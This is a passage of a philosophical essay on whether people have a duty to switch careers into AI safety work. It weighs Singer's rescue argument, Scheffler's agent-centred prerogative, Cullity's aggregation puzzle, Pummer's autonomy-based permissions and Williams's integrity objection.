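Care restricts his claim to competent individuals, which answers a common complaint about this debate, that most people take whatever work they can find. The engineer is competent in Care's sense. But Care starts from needs that people have now, and nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe. He includes future people in the moral community, which helps, but he would still have to compare a present lack of food with a risk. Also, Care rules out careers that provide *only* self-realisation, whereas hospitals need billing, so the engineer's work is already useful to others.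 Care's conclusion seems to fit a person who could relieve poverty but chooses to collect stamps better than it fits a person who could move from useful work to more useful work.

Kovac, a chemist, extends the view to fields of study. A scientist has already chosen a career, but can often still choose an area of research, a problem and a type of employer. Kovac thinks scientists whose work is meant to have practical uses should choose service over self-realisation wherever possible. He gives much more freedom to those who do purely fundamental research. On this view, a machine learning researcher should prefer making AI models safe to making advertisements more effective, while a pure mathematician could carry on as before.

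Kovac draws on Care, but Care thinks that putting service first is a duty, while Kovac presents it as a moral ideal for scientists. Kovac borrows an account of moral ideals on which falling short of one is not wrong, so the researcher who chose advertising would do nothing wrong. His view may well be more believable than Care's, but on that view the switch goes beyond what duty requires.

### Earning more, and the feeling that it is futile

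Unger extended Singer's argument in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). MacAskill credits him with suggesting in passing, on somewhat different grounds from MacAskill's own, that a person might deliberately take a high-paying job and give away much of the income. If that is right, an argument from rescue doesn't always favor working at a charity. A lawyer who is bad at AI policy but very good at mergers might have a duty to keep working on mergers and donate. If she instead had a satisfying but badly paid legal job, she might even have a duty to leave it for merger work.

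Unger also tried to explain why most people don't feel such a duty. Koltonski's *But I've Got My Own Life to Live* mentions Unger's idea of "futility thinking". When a great many people are in need and none of them stands out to us, we tend to feel that we needn't make sacrifices, because anything we did would seem hopelessly small. If Unger is right, that feeling is poor evidence about what we owe.

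An AI catastrophe seems likely to produce futility thinking, since it threatens eight billion people and nobody can point to a particular victim. The engineer could test herself by imagining that her new job would certainly save 24 children whose names she knew. If she would then feel obliged to take it, the sacrifice can't be her real reason for thinking she may refuse. But she shouldn't attribute all her pessimism to bias, because one worker's share of the field's effect may in fact be tiny.

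### The missing justification

In "Needs (Someone Else's), Projects (My Own), and Reasons" (2006), Buss challenges the permission to stay in a minimally helpful career. The permission needs a defence because other people badly need what she could do for them. Carbonell reports that Buss finds no defence that works, and so doubts that the permission is real, or at least that it has what Buss calls a "deep justification".

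Those two doubts have different consequences. If there is no permission, the engineer may have to switch. If there is a permission but nothing deeper explains it, she may stay, though she will have little to say to anyone who disagrees. Many moral beliefs lack a deeper explanation, and people reasonably keep some of them. Lange attributes to Buss the bolder thesis that it is *impossible* to justify pursuing our own minimally helpful projects. The failure of every defence so far wouldn't be enough to establish that, since someone may yet find a better one.

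Buss's challenge makes it harder for the engineer to take her freedom to choose for granted, as if only people who deny it had to argue their case. But the failure of the defences doesn't establish that she has a duty. That requires a principle such as Singer's, which also needs defending.

### A philosophy student with two offers

Lange tries to answer Buss with the case of a student about to finish a doctorate in philosophy. She can take a postdoctoral position at a prestigious university or a job helping people who are very badly off. She would much rather be a philosopher, but she recognises that she has strong moral reason to take the other job.

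The old fountain pen illustrated Lange's reply, which relies on two kinds of value that G. A. Cohen distinguished. A thing can be valuable as the particular thing it is (*particular value*) and because of someone's history with it (*personal value*). Both give us some reason to keep what we have even when we could replace it with something better. If the student dropped philosophy merely because another career scored higher, she would be treating her life's project as if only the amount of value in it mattered.

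A first-year undergraduate deciding between philosophy and AI policy has little history with either, so in her case Lange has to rely mostly on particular value. Cohen thought there is a reason not to destroy even a five-minute-old picture and use its pigment for a better one. Such a reason is believable but must be fairly weak. It could hardly justify letting someone die, and Lange admits he can't say how much weight a project's value should get.

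A reader commenting on Lange's essay asked why "be a good moral agent" isn't one of the student's projects too. If she has volunteered every weekend for six years, it surely is, and Lange's argument supports both careers. But if she has only wished she did more good, that hardly seems like a project with a history.

*Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons*, a 2025 chapter, argues that it is wrong simply to ignore the reasons a project gives us once we have acknowledged them. But the student would not be ignoring her reasons to do philosophy if she took it entirely seriously, grieved over leaving it, and still decided that the people she could help matter more.

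### The argument for a duty to switch

A *Study Guide* to Singer's essay sets out his argument as a short list of premises. An argument for moving into AI safety can take the same form:

1. An AI catastrophe would be very bad.
2. There is a real risk of one, and AI safety work can reduce it.
3. This person could get such work, and by doing it she would reduce the risk further.
4. She could do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
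5. If a person can reduce the risk of something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do it.
6. Therefore, she ought to move into AI safety.

Hardly anyone will dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is more doubtful than its counterpart in Singer's argument. Singer conceded that people need an expert assessment of the facts before they take sides on some public issues, but he thought famine was not one of them, because the facts about suffering were beyond dispute. The risk from AI is much more like the issues that he thought do need expert assessment. Still, premise 2 is only that the risk is real, and the engineer already believes that. Premise 3 will be false of many people and true of some, depending on how much one more worker adds.

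The main trouble is with premises 4 and 5. If we replace "of comparable moral importance" with "morally significant" in both, premise 5 is very hard to deny, but premise 4 is false of most people with settled lives. With the original wording, premise 4 is true of many people who satisfy premise 3, but premise 5 is far more controversial. It would be cheating to defend premise 5 in the moderate form, with the replaced wording, and then apply the strong form, with the original wording.

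The drowning child case doesn't support the strong form of Singer's principle. Muddy clothes are a trivial loss, so the case shows only that we must help when we would sacrifice almost nothing. Someone can consistently think that she must ruin her clothes to save a stranger's child but needn't give up her career to save one. Singer also argues that moral judgement is impartial, so we aren't entitled to give our own interests extra weight just because they are ours. But defenders of an agent-centred prerogative deny this, and asserting it won't persuade them.

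The strong form of premise 5 is therefore the argument's weakest premise. The moderate version looks much more plausible, but it applies to fewer people, such as the graduate with two similar offers. Even she has a duty to take the AI safety job only if it would do good, and more good than the alternatives.

### One rescue and decades of work

When you rescue the child from the pond, you know what you are giving up, the rescue takes a few minutes, and afterwards you can see that the child is alive. The engineer doesn't know what she is giving up, because she might love the new job or burn out within a year. The work could last for decades. And if no catastrophe happens, she won't be able to tell whether she helped prevent it, whether her colleagues would have managed without her, or whether there was ever any danger.

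Singer wrote that we have no obligation to give aid unless it is likely to be effective, and the engineer's work is very unlikely to be what prevents a catastrophe. Some people may also feel more obligated to rescue a child who is already drowning than to stop one from falling in, although Singer states both of his principles in terms of prevention.

An invented case helps separate the low probability of success from the large sacrifice. On the higher assumptions, accepting the offer gives the engineer about 3 chances in 10 million of saving everyone alive. Suppose you could have the same chance by wading into the pond once and pressing a button on the bottom. It would seem rather callous to walk past, even though you would get your clothes muddy and almost certainly achieve nothing.

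Now suppose that a dangerous beach needs a lifeguard for ten years. You would have to move there and earn a third less, and you would certainly save one child a month, or 120 altogether. Most people would admire you for taking the job, but far fewer would blame you for turning it down, even though the benefit is certain and you would see every child you saved.

If those reactions are right, a career seems different from the pond more because of the size and length of the sacrifice than because of the low probability. Singer would reply that the reaction to the lifeguard case is mistaken, and that keeping a salary and a house doesn't justify letting 120 children drown. Anyone who sides with the reluctant lifeguard needs to explain when a sacrifice is large enough to excuse her.

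### Judging each sacrifice alone or the running total

Cullity's 1994 article presents a puzzle. Suppose a sum of money is so large that you may refuse to spend it on saving one life. You give small amounts to aid agencies, and by the time you have saved a hundred people, your gifts add up to that sum. You could save one more person with another small gift. It is hard to see why you may refuse, since he needs help as badly as the first person did and your earlier gifts do nothing for him.

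On what Cullity calls the *iterative* approach, you judge each sacrifice on its own, and you must keep helping until the next one would by itself be too great. On the *aggregative* approach, you also count what you have already given up. The iterative approach leaves almost no time or money for a life of your own. In *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, Cullity (2009) points out that this problem arises even for people who give their own interests far more weight than other people's, as long as they accept that they must save a life when the sacrifice is very small and they have many chances to do so.

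He rejects the iterative approach with an argument in three steps:

1. We sometimes have a duty to help people with things other than survival, such as friendships and lifelong projects.
2. The fact that something would further a person's project can't give us a duty to help if it is wrong for her to pursue that project.
3. So if we do have such duties, it can't be wrong for people to pursue projects of that kind, as it would be if the iterative approach were correct.

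Koltonski illustrates this with someone who needs subway fare to get to an audition at Juilliard, the New York music school. If you ought to pay that person's fare, then a career in music can't be wrong.

In *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, a review of Cullity's book of the same name, Brand-Ballard doubts the second step. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, some of them yours and the rest stolen by you. Your interest in your own diamonds gives a passer-by *some* reason to fish out the bag, even if doing so would be wrong all things considered. In the same way, a drowning man's interest in his friends and hobbies could be a reason to save him, even if he ought to have spent less time on them.

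Koltonski agrees that people are entitled to space for lives of their own, but he thinks a world full of desperate need can deprive them of it. On his view, they still have the demanding duty, but they are also wronged. The engineer might then have to switch careers to reduce the danger from AI, and also have a serious complaint against whoever made that danger so great. This position seems coherent, though the complaint would not restore her free time.

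Cullity drew his distinction for long series of small sacrifices, and at first it makes no difference to the engineer. If she has never given up much for strangers, the sacrifice she now faces is also her total so far. So if losing a third of her pay and moving house excuses her on one approach, it also excuses her on the other.

The choice between the iterative and aggregative approaches matters to people who have already done a lot. On the iterative approach, a nurse who has spent fifteen years on low pay at a charity clinic gets no credit for those years, and may have to start again in AI safety. The choice would also matter to the engineer after she had moved. Rodriguez asks for one year. If the danger remains at the end of 2027, someone can ask for 2028 as well, and the extra year will seem a small sacrifice because the family has already moved. If each year is judged alone, the engineer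 could spend the rest of her working life in AI safety without ever having had a duty to choose it as a career. The aggregative approach handles her case better, because lost savings and missed promotions add up, and at some point she could say that she had done enough.

Cullity holds that, roughly, a person may refuse once her overall sacrifice is substantial enough that others could have a duty to help her avoid it. The engineer seems to qualify, since a stranger who could spare her family the move with one phone call probably ought to make it. But the threshold must be higher than this, because Cullity also thinks we may have to help someone avoid missing a flight if we can do so easily, and missing a flight is no excuse for letting a child drown. His book does set a higher threshold, and in its chapter *Requirement* (2004) he describes the resulting view as still demanding, though not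 puritanical.

The second total is the number of people she could save. The engineer might ask whether she would have to uproot her family for one stranger, decide that she wouldn't, and give the same answer for each of the 24. It would be odd to conclude that she needn't do it for all 24 together, when a single move would save them all. Cullity is wary of adding people together in this way, because each of them needs help as an individual. His caution is reasonable for a long series of separate rescues. But when one decision affects everyone at once, the numbers surely count, and a sacrifice too great to require for one life may not be too great for 24, or for 2,400.

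## A musician who could have been a doctor

In the cases so far, the person who might refuse to help would lose something by helping. The engineer would lose part of her salary, and the lifeguard would spend ten years on a beach for lower pay. Pummer describes a case in which you would gain by helping. You can spend decades working in medicine or as a musician. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much more, and you would be better off overall as a doctor. You would also save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. Pummer thinks it is still morally permissible to choose music.

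Few people would tell a young cellist with good grades in chemistry that it is wrong to go to a conservatoire. But she can't use the usual defence, that becoming a doctor would leave her worse off, because she would lose nothing overall. If her choice is permissible, either some permitting reasons have nothing to do with being worse off, or she had no requiring reason to become a doctor.

The description of this case rules out a musician who loves music and would be miserable on a hospital ward, but we tend to picture her that way and so conclude that she may keep playing. Readers may find it hard to set that picture aside, and may also doubt that a large income could make her better off overall.

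Pummer adds two more cases. In one, a musician could spend two years setting up a company that delivers medicine in developing countries far better than charities or governments can. He wouldn't enjoy it, but he would make a lot of money, save many lives and then go back to music. Apart from the money, this is close to what Rodriguez asks of her listeners. In the other, you can save a stranger from a collapsing building only by letting the rubble destroy your arms, but you would immediately get robotic arms that are stronger and more dexterous. Pummer thinks it is permissible to refuse in both cases. The verdict about the arms is the least secure, since refusing lets a person die when saving them would have left you with better arms.

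### The weight people may give to themselves

The best-known account of why people needn't always do the most good is based on how much they would have to give up. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982, Scheffler (1994) proposes an agent-centred prerogative, which is a permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they have from an impartial point of view. He distinguishes this from an older defence of looking after oneself. Henry Sidgwick argued that people know their own needs best and work hardest when they are partly working for themselves, so the world goes better if they don't attend to strangers all the time. On Sidgwick's argument, the cellist may practise only if her practising is good for the world in the long run, whereas a prerogative would let her practise even if it weren't.

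Scheffler also rejects a simple system of time off, in which people would have to do as much good as possible half the time and could do anything they liked the other half. Each person would alternate between being a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, with no limits on what they could do as an egoist.

His own version works by multiplication. You may count your own gains and losses up to M times as heavily as anyone else's. So you may turn down the best option as long as other people's loss is no more than M times what you would have lost by choosing it. Suppose M is 10 and helping would cost you a broken arm. You may refuse if you would be sparing a stranger something eight times as bad, but not if it is twenty times as bad. You are also free not to use the extra weight, so someone who gives up more than she has to does something supererogatory. (The letter M comes from Kagan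 (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, who complained that the original wording made little sense if taken literally. Scheffler later restated the idea in the same way.)

Some other ways of relaxing the duty ignore how much a person would have to sacrifice, which has implausible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* discusses the proposal that people need do only a fraction of the most good they can, such as two thirds. Someone who had done two thirds could then refuse to press a button that would do the rest, even if she would lose nothing by pressing it. Yet someone who could save six people by dying might still have to die to save four of them. A prerogative would not let her refuse to press the button, because M times zero is zero. If M is above 4, it would also let someone refuse to die to save four people.

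Unfortunately for Scheffler's account, the musician would also lose nothing by becoming a doctor. She would benefit, so no value of M excuses her, and the account implies that she must go to medical school. Someone who found the account convincing enough could conclude that the common verdict about musicians is wrong.

### How large the weight would have to be

The engineer would lose something by switching, so the formula could permit her to refuse. Suppose that switching would save 720 expected lives, the higher result of the earlier calculation, and that she would lose a fifth of the value of her own life. That is a large loss, like losing eight of forty good years. She may refuse only if M is at least 720 ÷ 0.2 = 3,600. If switching would save 7 lives for the same loss, M need only be 35.

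Once she has an offer, the figures are 2,400 and 24. The table shows how large M must be for her to be free to refuse, and includes a smaller sacrifice for comparison.

| Expected lives saved by switching | Cost is a fifth of her life's value | Cost is a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 35 | 350 |
| 24 | 120 | 1,200 |
| 720 | 3,600 | 36,000 |
| 2,400 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

Scheffler gives no value for M and calls the mathematical precision artificial, but common opinions about money suggest rough limits. Kagan remarks that most of us think we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. At $150,000 a year, the engineer would earn $6 million in forty years. If losing a share of that income takes away the same share of her life's value, then $10,000 is worth a six-hundredth of her life, and M must be at least 600. But she must ruin $200 worth of clothes, a thirty-thousandth of that income, to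 pull a child out of a pond, so M must be below 30,000.

If M is between 600 and 30,000, the engineer with an offer may refuse it on the lower assumptions, provided the move would take away a fifth of her life's value. On the higher assumptions, refusing would require an M of 12,000, and common opinion doesn't settle whether M is that high. If she would lose only a fiftieth, she would have to go. Both limits on M are crude and probably too low, because $10,000 probably matters less than proportionately to someone with a good income. They also rest on opinions that Singer thinks are mistaken. But an M in the thousands is less outrageous than it sounds, since anyone who thinks she may keep $10,000 while a stranger dies is already using an M in the hundreds.

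### Counting people who don't exist yet

These figures count only people who are alive now. Whether we have duties to future people is disputed, but suppose that they matter equally and that an AI catastrophe would prevent the lives of a thousand times as many people as are alive today. Then even 7 expected lives become about 7,000, and someone would need an M of 35,000 to justify keeping her job. That is above the limit set by the muddy clothes, so the same M would also permit her to leave the child in the pond.

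People who write about the far future often have much larger numbers in mind. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), a blog post reposted on the EA Forum, considers ten ways to escape the resulting demand, objects to each, and asks readers for better ones. One is that aliens may already occupy most of the universe, so humanity never had such a vast future to lose. But being 99.999 percent sure of this only divides the number by 100,000, and the post argues that what remains is still large enough to sustain the demand. Another is that friendship and rest are justified because they keep people productive. This is close to Sidgwick's argument, and it works less well when there is little time left to benefit from the rest.

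### When one goal swamps the others

This problem can arise even without considering future people. Suppose you are choosing between an office job and a job that does far more good. You decide that your family should count for 45 percent of the decision, your own happiness for 45 percent, and the good you do for others for 10 percent. You score the office job 9 out of 10 for both family and happiness, and the other job 3 for family and 2 for happiness.

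If you also score the good you would do out of ten, giving the office job 1 and the other job 9, the office job wins by 8.2 to 3.15. But careers may differ a thousandfold in how much good they do. If you enter 1 and 1,000 instead, the other job wins by about 102 to 8. Your family and your happiness no longer affect the result, since a job that scored zero for both would still win by 100 to 8. For the office job to win again, you would have to cut the weight on doing good from 10 percent to about 0.65 percent. A fixed M has the same weakness, because counting yourself M times is the same as counting everyone else at one part in M.

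One reply is that the 10 percent was meant as a share. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity doesn't have to give more when she hears of a charity that is a thousand times as effective. She gives the same tenth to the better charity. In the same way, the good she would do in a career could count for a tenth of her decision and no more.

That seems right about donations, but it is harder to apply to jobs. Scoring out of ten limits how much doing good can matter. But if every job above a certain level gets full marks, one that saves a hundred people counts the same as one that saves a million, and it would be strange not to care about the difference. Alternatively, she could set aside a tenth of her working life, which is about four years out of forty. That limit stays the same even if she learns that the stakes are higher. But it doesn't help an engineer who wants to stay where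 she is, because Rodriguez is asking for one year, which is less than the four she would set aside.

### Whether high stakes always win

Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much other people stand to lose. Perhaps dying is one of them, but it is hard to believe that giving up music for medicine is. Suppose a cellist knows that a plague will kill a billion people in other countries unless she becomes a doctor. Surely she must become one. So a permission to choose one's own career must lapse when the stakes for others are high enough.

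A permission can still protect people even if it gives way when the stakes are enormous. A doctor may have to break confidentiality when a patient is about to kill someone, but confidentiality still protects nearly all patients because such cases are rare. An agent-centred prerogative would protect people equally well if enormous stakes were rare. On the higher assumptions about AI safety work, however, every software engineer with a fair chance of a job in the field faces such stakes every year, so the prerogative would protect mainly people who have little to contribute.

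One way out is to treat tiny chances differently. The cellist in the plague story knows she would save a billion people, while the engineer with an offer has about a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Someone could hold that the permission gives way when a person would probably save lives, but not when they have only a minute chance of saving everyone. Someone with this view couldn't ignore minute chances altogether, because refusing to wade into the pond to press the button seemed callous. But they could consistently hold that a minute chance is enough to require muddying one's clothes, though not changing careers.

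This probably fits what many people think about the engineer, but it has an awkward consequence. If 10,000 people work in AI safety and each makes only a tiny difference to the risk, then none of them ever had a duty to work there, even if the field as a whole turns out to be why humanity survived.

### Killing a rich uncle

Kagan objects that a prerogative by itself would permit murder, because it considers how much other people lose but not whether you cause the loss. If M is large enough to let you keep $10,000 that could save a stranger, it is also large enough to let you kill your rich uncle to inherit $10,000. If you lower M until it forbids the murder, you will also have to give up the $10,000 to save the stranger.

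Scheffler replies that the two sacrifices differ. A person who kills her uncle for money also faces fear, shame, the risk of prison and perhaps a ruined character, so she gives up little or nothing by not killing him. A person who pays to save a stranger loses $10,000, and people tend to mind losing what they have more than not getting something new. For most people, therefore, M could be set high enough that they may keep the money but may not kill for it.

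A killer who has no conscience and won't get caught is a problem for Scheffler's view. He concedes that it seems to reward such a person, since only people with scruples are forbidden to kill. He doubts that killing would be good even for the psychopath, and adds that a world where people routinely killed for their projects would be far worse than one where they routinely failed to donate. But no single murder has all the effects of routine killing, and the prerogative applies to acts one at a time.

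So Scheffler considers adding a restriction, under which you may give your own interests extra weight only if you don't harm others in pursuit of something less than the best outcome. This forbids killing the uncle. But Scheffler also thinks nobody has found a good reason to forbid harming when it would prevent greater harm, so he has to explain why harming should matter here. Part of his answer is that people can learn and obey a ban on harming more easily than a demand to prevent harm, which is a reason to draw the line there when deciding which acts that fall short of the best outcome to allow. He claims only that a reason of this kind could exist, not that he has proved it is good enough. This modest defence still rebuts the charge that anyone who accepts a prerogative must also accept murder for profit.

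### Whether the permission has a justification

Kagan also asks why people should have a prerogative at all. Scheffler's argument is roughly as follows:

1. People care about their own projects out of all proportion to how much those projects matter from an impartial point of view.
2. An adequate morality has to take account of this fact about people.
3. One rational way to do so is to free them from the demand that they always do what is best overall.

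Kagan accepts that people are like this but asks why step 3 is a rational response. A consequentialist can also take account of people's attachments, by counting the hardship of abandoning a project among the bad effects of abandoning it. And the fact that people will favour themselves anyway can't make favouring themselves permissible, or we could excuse almost anything. If the aim is to give people's own points of view moral independence, he says, only egoism fully achieves it.

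He suggests two better defences, though he isn't sure that either works. The first is that a demand can't be a moral requirement if people lack the motivation to meet it. This looks weak when applied to AI safety, since thousands of people have moved into the field, many of them apparently for moral reasons. The second is that close relationships and commitments are valuable and would not survive unless morality left room for them. This is more plausible, but it applies better to the engineer's attachment to her family than to her job in billing software.

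Like Buss, Kagan treats the permission as suspect until someone justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption can be disputed. Many people are more certain that they needn't die to save two strangers than of any theory that might explain why.

### Choosing between different kinds of value

Even a fully justified prerogative would not help the musician. Pummer considers five other explanations of why she may refuse medicine.

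- **Uncertainty.** She might not be sure of the benefits to herself. But the case says that she is, and a gamble that was clearly in her interest would make no difference. If setting up the medicine company gave her an 80 percent chance of $100 million and a 20 percent chance of slightly more than music pays, she could still say no.
- **Difficulty.** Helping might be psychologically hard. But if she accidentally took a drug that made it easy, she still wouldn't have to help.
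- **Burdens.** Parts of the work might be bad in themselves, even if she came out ahead overall. But the permission seems to remain if we make the burdens very small.
- **Projects.** Helping might get in the way of a personal project. But she may refuse even if it wouldn't.
- **Preferences.** She might just prefer music. But a mere preference for not pressing a button doesn't excuse anyone from pressing it to save a life.

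This method is weak because he removes most of the explanations one at a time. If the permission survives without the difficulty, the remaining burdens may explain why. The choice between music and medicine is the best evidence against this possibility, since the musician is sure to gain and would enjoy both jobs equally.

His own explanation is that people have autonomy-based permitting reasons, which are permissions to choose between different ways their lives might go. On his Feature Choice View, you have such a reason if and only if your options differ in their valuable features, at least where no one else's rights are at stake. For example, music offers creativity and medicine offers wealth. The reason is stronger the more the options differ, in kind and in quantity, and the more you favour what is distinctive about the one you choose. Favouring it slightly is enough if the difference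 is large, but how strongly you favour it doesn't matter if the difference is tiny.

Pummer shows this with a choice between two careers that are exactly alike, except that you wear red-tinted glasses at work in one and green-tinted glasses in the other, and you don't care which. If you would save many lives in the green glasses and none in the red, you have to take the green career, even though it will take up decades of your life. For the same reason, you have to save someone even if it means muddying your shoes, however much you like them clean.

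This also helps with a puzzle that Kagan raised about earlier defences of the permission. If the cellist's reasons to play outweigh her reasons to save lives, it is hard to see how she could be free to give up music. If the two kinds of reason can't be compared, she would never have to stop playing, even for a minute to save someone. Kagan doubted that one account could avoid both problems. Permitting reasons seem to avoid both, because a strong enough one can block a duty to save lives but can never create a duty to play the cello.

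The Feature Choice View implies that a cellist who could work in AI policy has a strong permission to decline. An event planner who could organise AI safety conferences instead of wine fairs, for the same pay and in the same town, faces a choice much more like the one between red and green glasses. If Pummer is right, someone who follows 80,000 Hours' advice and finds the AI safety version of her current job has only a weak permission to refuse it. The engineer is somewhere in between, because she would still be writing software, but for different people, for a different purpose and in another town.

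His view also gives some support to Cholbi's claim that people have more freedom in choosing careers than in choosing jobs, since careers usually differ from each other more than jobs do. But on his view, the graduate who seemed to have no excuse for choosing advertising over testing AI models may have one if she values the wit and variety of advertising.

### Where the permission stops

Autonomy-based reasons don't permit serious harm. Pummer imagines that you are driving to an interview that would start your music career, and that you will go into medicine if you miss it. You can save a life by donating one dollar, but slowing down to do so would make you miss the interview. He thinks you may drive on. But if you could arrive on time only by speeding up, and the fumes would later kill a distant stranger, he thinks you may not speed up. His account therefore avoids Kagan's objection about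 the uncle, though mainly because he restricts it to exclude such cases. He suggests that these permissions exist to give people moral breathing room, which doesn't include violating someone's right not to be harmed.

The permission also belongs mainly to the person whose life it is. Suppose you are driving a bus, and a passenger is on her way to the same kind of interview. She mildly prefers music, so you mildly prefer it for her. In that case, you must slow down and donate the dollar. On this view, a father's faint wish that somebody else's daughter become a violinist could not give him a strong permission to let people die.

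How much the musician would gain can matter as well. If setting up the medicine company would also make him much happier and healthier and bring him many close friends, Pummer thinks he might have to do it. But if music is his sole passion and he could never return to it, he is allowed to refuse no matter how much better off the company would make him.

That last claim is about benefits to the musician, not the number of lives. Pummer gives no number at which lives outweigh autonomy. But his permitting reasons must be strong enough, and the requiring reason presumably grows with the number of people, so it seems that enough lives would outweigh autonomy. The cellist in the plague story must then become a doctor, which is the right answer. But the Feature Choice View still doesn't explain how the engineer should count a very small chance of saving eight billion people.

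Pummer also doesn't settle why people have this kind of autonomy. One proposal is that they own their bodies and possessions, and that this ownership would mean little if they were constantly morally required to use them in particular ways. Another is that it is valuable to be free to choose between options without being morally required to take one of them. Pummer admits that the second proposal can sound like wishful thinking, since something isn't true just because it would be nice. Kagan's demand for a justification therefore applies to the musician's permission as much as to Scheffler's prerogative.

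### Sacrifices over a lifetime

Pummer thinks the musician has a requiring reason to save distant strangers, though some philosophers would deny this. He argues that if someone is drowning thousands of miles away and you can put a lifebuoy within reach by pressing a button, you have a strong reason to press it. If a thousand people are drowning, each of them gives you such a reason. So he thinks requiring reasons to help are everywhere, including reasons to take up certain careers.

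Like the iterative approach, this threatens to leave nobody any free time, because keeping an hour for yourself never does much to justify letting someone die. Pummer's solution is that the sacrifices you could or will make over your whole life strengthen your permission to refuse one now, since the hours add up to years. Cullity's aggregative approach also adds up sacrifices, but mostly those a person has already made, whereas Pummer includes future ones.

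Pummer leaves open here whether the sacrifices that count are those a person *could* make or those she *will* make. A miser could help a great deal over his lifetime but never will, and it would be odd if the help he isn't going to give excused him from helping today. Elsewhere he has suggested that the sacrifices that count are those a person reasonably expects to make. On that version, if the engineer has good reason to think she will go on giving away a tenth of her income until she retires, she has more freedom to turn down the non-profit than a colleague who has never given anything and doesn't intend to.

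The musician doesn't need to count future sacrifices to justify her choice. Pummer thinks she could choose music even if becoming a doctor were her only chance ever to help anyone. Most people who rely on future sacrifices do need to count them, and a short timeline makes those sacrifices less certain. An engineer who plans to do her share in her fifties, once her children have left home, can count those years now only if she expects to have them. If she agrees with Rodriguez that 2027 may be the last year when people can affect the risk from AI, she can still plan to give money to a malaria charity in 2040, but she has to discount that plan by the chance that nobody will be alive to receive the money.

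## George, the chemist offered weapons work

Pummer's musician may turn down medicine even though she would be better off as a doctor. George, in an older and more famous case, would also be better off in the job he refuses. Bernard Williams presented the case in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because of poor health. His wife supports the family, they struggle to look after their small children, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare.

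George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George refuses, the post will go to another young chemist, who doesn't share his scruples and would push the research along faster. The other man's zeal worries the older chemist, which is one reason he wants George to have the job. George's wife, to whom he is deeply attached, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

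A utilitarian (a consequentialist who wants the most well-being overall) would tell George to take the job, because his family would suffer less and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he also objects to the idea that it is obviously right.

### A commitment as one more input

For a consequentialist, George is as responsible for what he knowingly fails to prevent as for what he does, so his decision depends on how keen his rival is. If the rival were lazy, George could refuse with a clearer conscience, but because the rival is keen, George must take the job. Williams starts instead from the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If George takes the job, developing the weapons becomes his project rather than another man's.

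People have projects of many kinds, from getting enough to eat to ending a war. If someone's project is fairly trivial, such as finishing a crossword when a neighbour needs a lift to hospital, Williams thinks it perfectly reasonable to tell her that her satisfaction was counted but outweighed. He calls deeper projects commitments, and says that a person can be committed to a cause, another person, an institution or a career. He asks how anyone could see a project he has built his life around as "one satisfaction among others, and a dispensable one", just because other people's projects have changed the utilitarian calculation.

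Williams says that demanding this attacks George's integrity, by which he means a kind of wholeness in which what a person does comes from what he cares about most. Integrity in this sense is different from honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity* explains that Williams didn't consider it a virtue, because he thought a virtue either moves people to act well, as benevolence does, or enables them to, as courage does, and integrity does neither.

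Many readers took George's case as a counterexample to utilitarianism, one in which it gives the wrong advice. Venkatesh (2024) says in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem* that Williams later denied arguing this way. Venkatesh thinks the objection is about what it would be like to accept utilitarianism. Someone who really accepted it would have to regard her own projects as no more important than a stranger's, and as things she could drop. On this reading, Williams claims that such a person couldn't be committed to anything, so the objection could succeed even if George ought to take the job.

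### Why cost is a different complaint

The job would bring George a salary and relieve his wife and children, and he would give up both by refusing. It would therefore be strange for him to complain that morality requires too much of him.

Williams argues that a consistent utilitarian can give little weight, and perhaps none, to George's misery at the laboratory as a reason to refuse the job. If taking the job is best before anyone counts George's guilt, then by utilitarian standards he would be feeling guilty about doing the right thing. Williams compares this with a society in which a prejudiced majority can't bear the sight of a small and harmless minority. If the majority's discomfort counts, and there is enough of it, removing the minority may be best by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who wants to avoid that result should ignore distress that people feel only because they hold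 views a utilitarian thinks irrational, which would include George's guilt.

George himself doesn't count his guilt as a downside of the job. It expresses his judgement that the work is wrong. Even if a pill could stop him feeling guilty, he would have the same reason to refuse the job.

Williams says there is a real question about how to limit a seemingly boundless duty to improve the world, but he sets it aside. If the engineer who writes billing software objects to losing a third of her pay and moving her family, she is objecting to how much she would have to give up, and George's case doesn't support that objection. It would support her only if she had built her life around her present work, and liking the work and the people is not enough for that.

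### A safety post at a company she wants to stop

In a hypothetical case, a statistician has campaigned for five years for a ban on superintelligent AI, and a company trying to build it offers her a highly paid job testing its models for dangerous behaviour. The recruiter points out that the company will go ahead whether or not she joins, and that the next candidate thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

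This is very close to George's situation. The job conflicts directly with what she believes, refusing it won't stop the company, and her replacement would probably do it worse. The main difference is that George would be doing the very research he opposes, only more slowly, whereas she would be trying to make the models less dangerous. She is more like a chemist who designs the safety locks at the weapons laboratory. But if the company can release its next model sooner because of her tests, she is also helping to build what she thinks nobody should build. (Whether that would make her responsible for harm is a separate matter.)

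In his article on career choice, MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but argues that integrity gives a person no reason to avoid a controversial job in two kinds of case. In one, she has no deep commitment against the job. Many people feel vaguely uneasy about AI companies but haven't built their lives around opposing them, and many students haven't yet formed deep commitments of any kind.

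In the other, her commitment rests on a mistake. MacAskill imagines a climate campaigner who hates the idea of working for a petrochemical company because such companies damage the climate. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and giving away her salary, her deeper commitment favours the job, and MacAskill thinks integrity requires her to revise her attitude. His historical example is Friedrich Engels, who worked in a job he hated at a capitalist family firm to pay for Karl Marx's research and printing. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing the job.

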